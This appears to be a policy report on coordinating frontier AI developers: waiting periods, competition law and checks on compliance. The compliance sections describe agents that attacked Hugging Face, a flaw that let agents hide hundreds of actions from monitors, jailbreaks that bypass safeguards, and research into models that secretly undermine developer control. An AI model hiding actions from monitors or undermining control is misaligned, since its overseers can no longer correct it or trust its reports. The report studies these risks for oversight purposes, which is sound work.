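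How much a wait slows progress depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. Suppose building the next model takes 120 days with the newest model's help, and research goes half as fast with the older one. During a 60-day wait, the developer does 30 days' worth of work, so it finishes after 150 days instead of 120. A 90-day wait would bring the total to 165 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would bring it to only 127. But if automation cut the job to 30 days, a 60-day wait would double it, and even a 14-day wait would add almost a quarter. The rule therefore slows progress proportionally most when the loop is fastest, which is an advantage over a fixed testing interval.

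The waiting period still doesn't control releases. A company could sell a model to the public on the first day and would be barred only from using it in its own frontier research. Rivals might then use the public version to build their own models, so a shared rule would have to cover those rivals too.

| Arrangement | Participants | Main term | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Each company |
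| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, if they launch it | Common standards for tests, incidents and auditors | The authority, with powers still unstated |
| Paris call | Six countries and ten companies | Some independent testing | Unclear |
| OpenAI's capability limits | All frontier developers, if they agree | Proof of safeguards before passing each limit | Unstated |
| Amodei's waiting period | All frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build later ones | Government |
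| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic | The same restriction for 14 days | Anthropic |

None of these amounts to a release protocol. The accord has broad membership but weak terms, while the two November proposals have stronger terms but no other members yet. Some critics would go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. A drafter who wants developers to sign voluntarily can require much less than a legislator can.

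### How much one outsider matters

A drafter must often choose between strict terms that only some developers will sign and looser terms that all of them might. The drafter can compare these options by estimating the total risk across all developers. Suppose five developers each make four releases in a year, and each release independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all five follow a shared protocol that cuts the risk to 0.1% per release, the total falls to about 2%.

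If one developer stays out and carries on as before, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁶ × 0.99⁴, so the total risk is about 5.5%. The outsider makes a fifth of the releases but accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining risk.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No protocol, 1% per release | 18.2% |
| All five at 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Four at 0.1%, one outsider at 1% | 5.5% |
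| Four at 0.01%, one outsider at 1% | 4.1% |
| Four at 0.1%, one outsider at 0.5% | 3.5% |
| All five at 0.2% | 3.9% |

If the four members made their own releases ten times safer, the total risk would fall from 5.5% to 4.1%. Persuading the fifth developer, an outsider, just to halve its risk would lower the total more, to 3.5%. The members could even accept terms that allowed almost three times as much risk per release (about 0.28%), and the total would still fall if those terms persuaded the outsider to join.

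The outsider may also gain customers while the others wait. If it made eight releases instead of four, the total risk would rise to about 9%, still half of what it would be without a protocol. Four willing developers therefore have a good reason to go ahead without the fifth.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the releases as independent. A capability jump could defeat every member's safeguards at once, especially if they all use the same ones, and full membership would not help with that. The calculation also assumes that signing makes a developer safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. A developer that signs but changes nothing leaves the total at 5.5% and may make everyone else less alert.

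The protocol could have two levels. The lower level would bind every developer willing to report incidents and accept outside tests, and a smaller group would also accept a duty to delay releases. The accord's regular meetings would be a natural place to negotiate the lower level, and the planned standards authority could handle the higher one. Developers might treat the minimum as sufficient, so the protocol should give the levels different names and bar developers at the lower level from claiming the higher one in their advertising.

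### Chinese developers and open weights

The longer the delay, the more developers have to sign. On Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers, a delay of more than a few months could let an American company that stayed out overtake one that signed. A delay of more than six to twelve months could put a Chinese developer in front.

Shorter delays use up the lead more slowly. In the earlier example, each wait of 60 to 90 days set a developer back by 30 to 45 days. With two such waits a year, a nine-month lead would last three to four and a half years if Chinese developers kept up their current pace. They might slow down too, since followers learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train on answers from the leaders' models. Amodei wants restrictions on that kind of copying as well as on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace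 AI development*.

Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that concern about China catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The point about short pauses still holds for delays of weeks, and the one about export controls probably still holds in part. The point about fear of the Party now looks weak. In July 2026, an OpenAI executive said that Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 could undermine the leading companies' business model, according to Inc. Russia.

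The protocol would be better with Chinese developers in it, but they have little reason to accept terms that also aim to keep China behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. American developers could still offer narrower terms that don't require either side to give up its position. The obvious place to start is notice of serious incidents, because an escaped model or a widely usable jailbreak threatens both countries. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for such incidents.

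Open weights pose a problem in every country. Under the coordinated pausing scheme, members would not publish the weights of frontier models. Some developers have built their business on publishing weights and would refuse this term. A shared protocol could instead ask them to run the agreed tests and give 60 days' notice before publishing the weights of a model above a threshold.

That notice would be valuable because open weights limit how long any safeguard on access can work. If downloadable models reach a dangerous ability nine months after the best hosted ones, a perfect ban on misuse of the hosted models would delay an attacker by nine months, until the attacker could use a downloaded model. The members should use those months to build protections that will still work afterward, such as repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A longer delay by the members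 alone would achieve much less.

### Responding to an incident together

The members can share some protections without waiting for anyone, and incident response may be the easiest to share. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Under a rule requiring every member to search its records within 24 hours of such a disclosure, OpenAI might have identified the source about three days sooner. The attack was already over, but other agents with the same faults could have done more damage in the meantime.

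A common procedure needs a trusted go-between. Alaga and Schuett considered having developers help investigate one another's dangerous models, but doubted that this was politically feasible, partly because of confidentiality. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, developers scrutinising one another was among the least popular ideas, although more people agreed with it than disagreed. An outside evaluator could receive the details and pass on only what the others need. A clause might read:

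> A member reports a model's escape, a serious unauthorised intrusion or a universal jailbreak to the evaluator within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect it. The evaluator removes trade secrets and sends the other members a description and, where safe, a way to test for the same fault. Each member reports within 72 hours whether its own models are affected and what it has done. The evaluator may extend either period for a member that is still containing an active attack.

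Under such a clause, the Amazon researchers' method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would have gone to every member if the evaluator had judged it serious enough. If other developers had confirmed within three days that their models could produce the same exploit, the American government would have had better evidence on whether Fable posed an unusual danger.

Early reporting is risky because it gives more people details of a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A company may hesitate to report a suspicion that could turn out to be wrong, so members should agree not to treat a prompt report as an admission of a breach. They should also rehearse the procedure, because a company that has to look up the evaluator's telephone number during an escape will probably miss the deadline.

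### The objection that common standards protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Futurism made a related point about Anthropic's call in June, arguing that slowing down now would cement the company's dominance. Altman acknowledged the danger in July, when he said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers close the market nor look like collusion.

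This objection is partly right. Suppose a full outside review costs $30 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion a year but 10% for one that earns $300 million. A delay can also protect the company already selling the best model, because it keeps its customers while a challenger waits to release a better one.

Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to frontier companies. A start-up that builds a video product on someone else's model would not need a safety case for a frontier model. This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for a small developer about to reach the frontier, which would take on the full burden of complying just as it became a serious competitor.

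Better terms can reduce that cost. If five members needed one $30 million review each and had combined revenue of $100 billion, a fee of 0.15% of revenue would pay for all five reviews, and the company with $300 million in revenue would owe $450,000. Members could also share their test tools and give newcomers a vote on the rules. Each model's delay should end once its safety case is good enough, because a fixed date for everyone would keep developers in their current order.

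The waiting period might even help challengers. Anthropic's trial applies to models that advance the frontier, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A company whose new model matched the leader's could immediately use it to help develop its next one, and so catch up a little. This makes the rule fairer to newcomers but less attractive to leaders, who may feel more pressure to cut corners as their lead shrinks.

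Rules that favour incumbents can still reduce the risk of catastrophe, but outsiders are less likely to join if they believe the main purpose is to exclude them. The membership calculation shows how much one missing developer can matter. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said in September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to start giving the public more assurance. Companies could begin by publishing the draft terms and inviting smaller and foreign developers to propose changes before the founding members sign.

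## Keeping the agreement within competition law

The delay clause in the previous section would be a written promise between competing companies to keep products off the market. Competition law exists largely to stop such promises, even well-meant ones. Drafters therefore need to know which terms rivals can agree between themselves, which an independent body should set, and which probably need new legislation.

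### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A developer that holds back a model on its own does not break this rule, because it has made no agreement. Its rivals can then choose to do the same, since courts have refused to treat parallel conduct alone as a conspiracy. But an informal understanding between two competitors can count as an agreement, even without a signed contract.

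Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two developers agreed to use the same test for biological risk, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, but it might condemn per se an agreement to keep their next models off the market until March. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit.

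The outright ban has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football instead of rejecting it automatically, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that developers with an independent auditor and objective tests could argue for similar treatment. The comparison is weak for an agreed pause, though, because AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything.

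Even a court that weighed the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not argue that competition was too dangerous in their industry. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that if courts accepted safety as an excuse, companies would soon cite many other social goals.

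Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Developers have a stronger argument when an agreement helps competition. For example, a shared safety test would let buyers compare products and developers compete on safety. That argument gives little support to an agreed delay, which leaves buyers with fewer products to compare.

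Losing such a case is expensive because courts triple the damages. Suppose a two-month delay makes a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to 50 million customers during those months. They lose $100 million, the court awards $300 million, and the plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one member. A leading developer could afford that, so the greater deterrents are probably years of litigation and, for agreements that courts treat as automatically illegal, possible criminal charges. State attorneys general and private customers can sue over an agreement even if the federal government does not.

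### Sorting the terms by risk

The legal risk rises as an agreement leaves each company less freedom to decide what to sell and when. The ratings below are predictions, since courts have little experience with such agreements.

| Term | Risk | What could make it unlawful | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Low | Members also exchange business plans, costs or customer details | An outside evaluator removes these before passing anything on |
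| Common tests | Low to moderate | Members choose tests that shut out smaller rivals | An open standards body sets the tests |
| Common thresholds | Moderate | One crossing stops every member's sales | An independent body sets the threshold, and each developer chooses its response |
| Agreed release delays | High | Rivals promise one another to withhold products | Each developer decides alone on shared evidence, or a law requires the delay |
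| Agreed limits on the pace of development | Very high | Rivals limit innovation even when no model has failed a test | A law sets the limit |

What competitors discuss matters as much as why they discuss it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as legally safer than discussions of model capabilities, release timing and investment in training. The incident clause in the previous section mostly keeps to the safer topics, because the evaluator passes on only technical details. Capability scores are more sensitive, which is another reason to send them to the evaluator rather than directly to rivals.

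In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Yet the tests that matter most for a release decision take place before release.

A standards body also needs independence. One expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a body could work under existing law, while another warned that industry groups have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be more vulnerable to this charge if they wrote its rules alone. Smaller developers and outside specialists should have votes, and the body should publish its reasons for each threshold. Members can share the cost of testing but should never agree on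 a minimum price to pay for it, because a court would treat that as price fixing.

For delays, the detail that matters most is whose model has to wait. Suppose an independent body's rule is that no model above a threshold can launch until it passes a safety review. The rule holds back only the model that fails, and the delay ends when its developer fixes the fault, much as with product certification. In a coordinated pause, rivals whose models have not failed also stop. Felstead finds the mutual-auditor version of the pausing scheme more defensible than a direct contract between developers, but sees the same problem in it, since one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market. A safer version would read:

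The evaluator publishes each model's results against the common threshold. Each member then decides alone whether and when to release its own model, and records its reasons. Members do not discuss release dates, training plans or prices with one another. No member has to delay a model because another member's model has failed.

This wording defeats much of the purpose of the conditional commitment, because each company can again gain by releasing first unless customers or courts punish carelessness. Felstead points out that a pause works because the parties commit to it, notify and check one another, and penalise anyone who cheats, but these features also prove that an agreement exists. So the legally safest terms mostly offer only partial protection. After a capability jump, developers may need months to show that their safeguards are sufficient, and an agreement that gives them all that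 time carries the most legal risk.

### Protections and their limits

**Agency guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce the Sherman Act, issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In a separate 2014 statement, which remains a useful model, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. New guidance could extend this to sharing information about jailbreaks and escaped models. Developers would learn from it what the agencies intend to challenge, but it could not bind a state or a private plaintiff. A court might still find it persuasive.

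A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states its view of a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Most experts on the November panel opposed a special exemption. Several wanted guidance or letters of this kind, and one pleaded for prompt replies. A drafter should request separate reviews of the testing terms and the delay terms, so that doubts about the delay terms don't hold up the tests.

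The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must weigh a qualifying project's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright, and a losing defendant can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the example above would be $100 million instead of $300 million. A 2004 amendment gave standards bodies similar protection, but it does not cover the companies that take part in them. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help with shared tests but not with a pause. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information contains an outright antitrust exemption. Felstead thinks some exchanges between AI developers might fit its wording, but recommends that Congress say explicitly that the law covers them.

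The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers broader protection, because it covers private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. It allows the president, or an agency acting for him, to bring competitors into a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. A company sued later can then defend itself by proving that it was carrying out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A delay in releasing a model with dangerous cyber abilities could arguably qualify, but the law exists mainly to help companies increase supply. Using it would also require a willing president, and Trump has dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as a scam.

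Felstead proposes amending the joint-research statute to allow output limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. According to 김, in *오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중*, the bill was part of the annual defence bill in September but was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. As described, it would cover reports of an escaped model but not an agreement to delay a release.

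A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would be simpler, and it would largely remove the antitrust problem because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. Several of the Chamber's experts did not trust Congress to write an exemption, partly because a statute is harder to correct than guidance when the technology changes. A mandatory threshold could become outdated in the same way, so Congress would do better to let a regulator update it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists other legal risks besides antitrust, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

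### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements as a group. Common safety tests could plausibly meet the four conditions. An agreed pause would have difficulty meeting the indispensability condition if reviewing each model separately would work nearly as well, and the consumer benefit condition if most of the benefit went to people who never buy the product.

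### The disputes of late 2026

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Google on 18 September in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say made subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent paying users nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies said competition was too strong for any one developer to slow down alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026). The plaintiffs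 don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation.

The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman's clearest promise that day was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which would not delay anything by itself. Anthropic also released a new model during OpenAI's September pause, which is hard to reconcile with a common slowdown. But the plaintiffs may find better evidence in private messages, since OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks. The talks he described were lawful, but a court would want to know whether the companies also discussed release dates or the pace of training.

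SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs objected in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

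Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two positions are partly compatible, because Lehane was defending conversations about safety, while Amodei also wants companies to agree limits on the rate of progress. OpenAI is probably right that most technical exchanges need no waiver, and Amodei is right that an agreed limit would need government support. But the waiver he described might protect only the conversations, and not a resulting agreement to delay.

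Current and former antitrust officials were skeptical of the request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together sounded like "moat-digging", or seeking protection from new competitors. He had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may still support clear rules for ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Smaller rivals also objected. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules while shielded by an antitrust waiver.

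The White House Accord offers very little legal protection. It is a voluntary text about internal controls and audits, and a president's signature on it does not change the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their price-fixing programme, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity. The accord might make the current administration less likely to sue over the meetings it encourages. But private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, and a new administration takes office in January 2029, so what members say at a meeting in 2026 could still be used as evidence under officials who never supported the accord. Members should have a lawyer present and follow a written agenda that excludes release dates.

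## Checking that each developer complies

Under the legally safest agreement, each developer decides alone when to release its model. A developer's rivals can then rely on it to comply only if someone outside the company checks that it did.

### Five promises to check

Most of a shared protocol depends on five promises. The table pairs each with a practical check and something that the check could miss.

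| Promise | Main check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights | Different filters, tools or settings around the same weights |
| The developer ran the tests as described | Read the transcripts and repeat some of the tests | Runs that the developer never recorded |
| Safeguards are switched on | Send test requests from ordinary accounts without warning | Exemptions for certain customers or staff |
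| Staff are not using a stronger, undeclared model | Compare computing logs with declared projects | Gains from better tools, or computers missing from the logs |
| A pause is real | Check that the logs show the named runs stopping | Continued work on algorithms, data and smaller models |

A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file of weights. Changing one number in the file changes the code, so an evaluator can record the fingerprint during testing and compare it with that of the file on the servers that customers use. Developers may compress a model before launch to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost the same. The protocol should require them to declare the compression and let the evaluator repeat some tests on the compressed version.

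Members also need to know how thorough each check was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. If members attached a level to every finding, readers could tell whether it came from a review of a company's paperwork or an inspection of its systems.

### Records, repeat tests and logs

Document review is the check that takes the fewest resources. An evaluator reads the safety case, the test results and the minutes of the release decision, and looks for gaps and contradictions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The method works poorly if a company leaves out an unfavourable document or writes a favourable one after the fact. Members could limit backdating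 by giving the evaluator their plans in advance. If Anthropic had done this with the original start date of its next training run, an outsider could have confirmed that the January start was a real delay.

Repeating the tests gives stronger evidence. Suppose a developer reports 200 results and ten are false. An evaluator who repeats 20 tests at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and repeating 60 raises the chance to about 97%. But if only one result is false, 60 repeats would include it 30% of the time, and that result could be the one that kept the model below a threshold. The evaluator should therefore repeat every test that decided which safeguards apply, and a random sample of the rest. Repeating a test won't reveal that it was badly designed, because a badly designed test can give the same misleading score twice.

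To check safeguards, an evaluator can send harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests from ordinary customer accounts. By the rule of three, 300 requests at random times would very probably reveal a filter that is switched off 1% of the time. This works only if the developer can't recognise the accounts. The evaluator also needs a list of exemptions, because a test from an ordinary account can't show what a favoured customer or an employee can do.

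Computing logs are the most useful records for finding an undeclared model, since training a large one occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its declared projects account for 95% of their time over 90 days. The missing 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours. If the developer's last large pre-training run used 50,000 chips for 90 days, the gap is a tenth of that run. That is too little to repeat the run but could be enough for a lot of further training on an existing model, so the evaluator would have to ask about fairly small gaps. The developer writes the logs itself, so the evaluator should compare them with electricity bills and cloud invoices. The evaluator could still miss computers that the developer rents through an undisclosed partner.

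Logs can also show that a particular training run stopped, but the value of a pause depends on what else continues. OpenAI, for example, kept running evaluations in August. Running a model to answer test questions uses chips in much the same way as running it to produce material for later training, so a log of chip use may not distinguish the two. The evaluator would need to see the purpose of each job and compare copies of the model saved before and after the pause.

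Incident reports cover failures that scheduled checks miss, but only if the developer notices and reports them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so evaluators should also accept reports from victims. They should also sample the monitoring alerts that a developer's staff have closed. If 3 of 100 alerts sampled from 2,000 closed ones were incidents that the developer should have reported, the best estimate is 60 unreported incidents in total, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 170. The estimate is imprecise, but even one such alert would prove that the developer's list of reported incidents was incomplete.

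### How embedded evaluation has worked so far

An embedded evaluator can follow up on a suspicious record the same day. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised such evaluators employee-like access. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

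Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use, and that tests of a finished model can't reveal these procedures. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time. But the Hugging Face attack did begin in an internal evaluation, and a test of the finished model could not verify most of the five promises.

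A pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August is the best evidence that deep access finds real faults. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. A shared protocol should give evaluators time to return and repeat a successful attack, because members need more than the developer's word that a repair works.

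Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* dates the announcement to 15 October and says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. This exception matters because a design change could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

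OpenAI announced contracts with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, noted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR is to look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and then test OpenAI's monitors. Apollo is investigating whether models secretly undermine their developers' control. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers.

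The terms differ a good deal, even at the same company.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | Contact with staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | Broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk teams see | Open, with encouragement to share | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
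| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Staff that OpenAI authorises | Redactions, whose effect Apollo may explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Staff that OpenAI approves in advance | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce's team has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit for a shared protocol, because rivals can't otherwise learn much about undeclared internal use. Rivals also won't receive the full report, which will go to a committee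 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over Apollo's access during the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

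Both men could be accurately describing the same arrangement. A single run can contain a huge amount of evidence but still be too narrow to support a claim about every model OpenAI's staff use. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Members could avoid much of this by agreeing on a list of evidence for each promise before an evaluator arrives.

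More access won't help much if evaluators lack the time to use it. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who rely on AI models to check AI models may also miss the same problems the models miss, so people should verify a random sample of that analysis by hand.

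### Staff disclosure and the October dismissals

Employees may know about breaches that don't appear in any log. Suppose 200 people know that their company is using an undeclared model, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 33%.

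OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

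OpenAI maintained that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, it described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed in their open letter. It did not explain the breach, saying it generally kept individual employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that preserving the ability to monitor frontier models required an industry-wide commitment.

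The two accounts may overlap, since an employee could share something the company considered confidential while sincerely believing the job required it. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November contract with METR is evidence against this, although the narrower scope could mean that OpenAI has pulled back somewhat.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI disputed his account. The embedded pilots don't fully solve this problem. If an employee outside Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers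 worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule would give someone who knew about a hidden model good reason to stay silent. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the list, but asking could reveal the source.

A shared protocol could protect confidential material without requiring permission for every conversation:

Any employee may privately report a suspected breach to the evaluator. The employee may show the evaluator relevant documents on the developer's premises but may not send copies elsewhere. The developer may not punish an employee for using this channel. If the developer dismisses someone who has used the channel, that person may ask an outside arbitrator to review the decision, and the developer must give the arbitrator its reasons in writing.

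The ban on sending copies elsewhere is a clear rule that the company can enforce, and an arbitrator could use the written reasons to test an explanation like OpenAI's without publishing it. Employees can still be mistaken or have a grudge, so an evaluator should treat their reports as a reason to look for evidence.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and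 staff. METR's stated policy doesn't mention investors or ordinary employees, so it doesn't fully address his concern.

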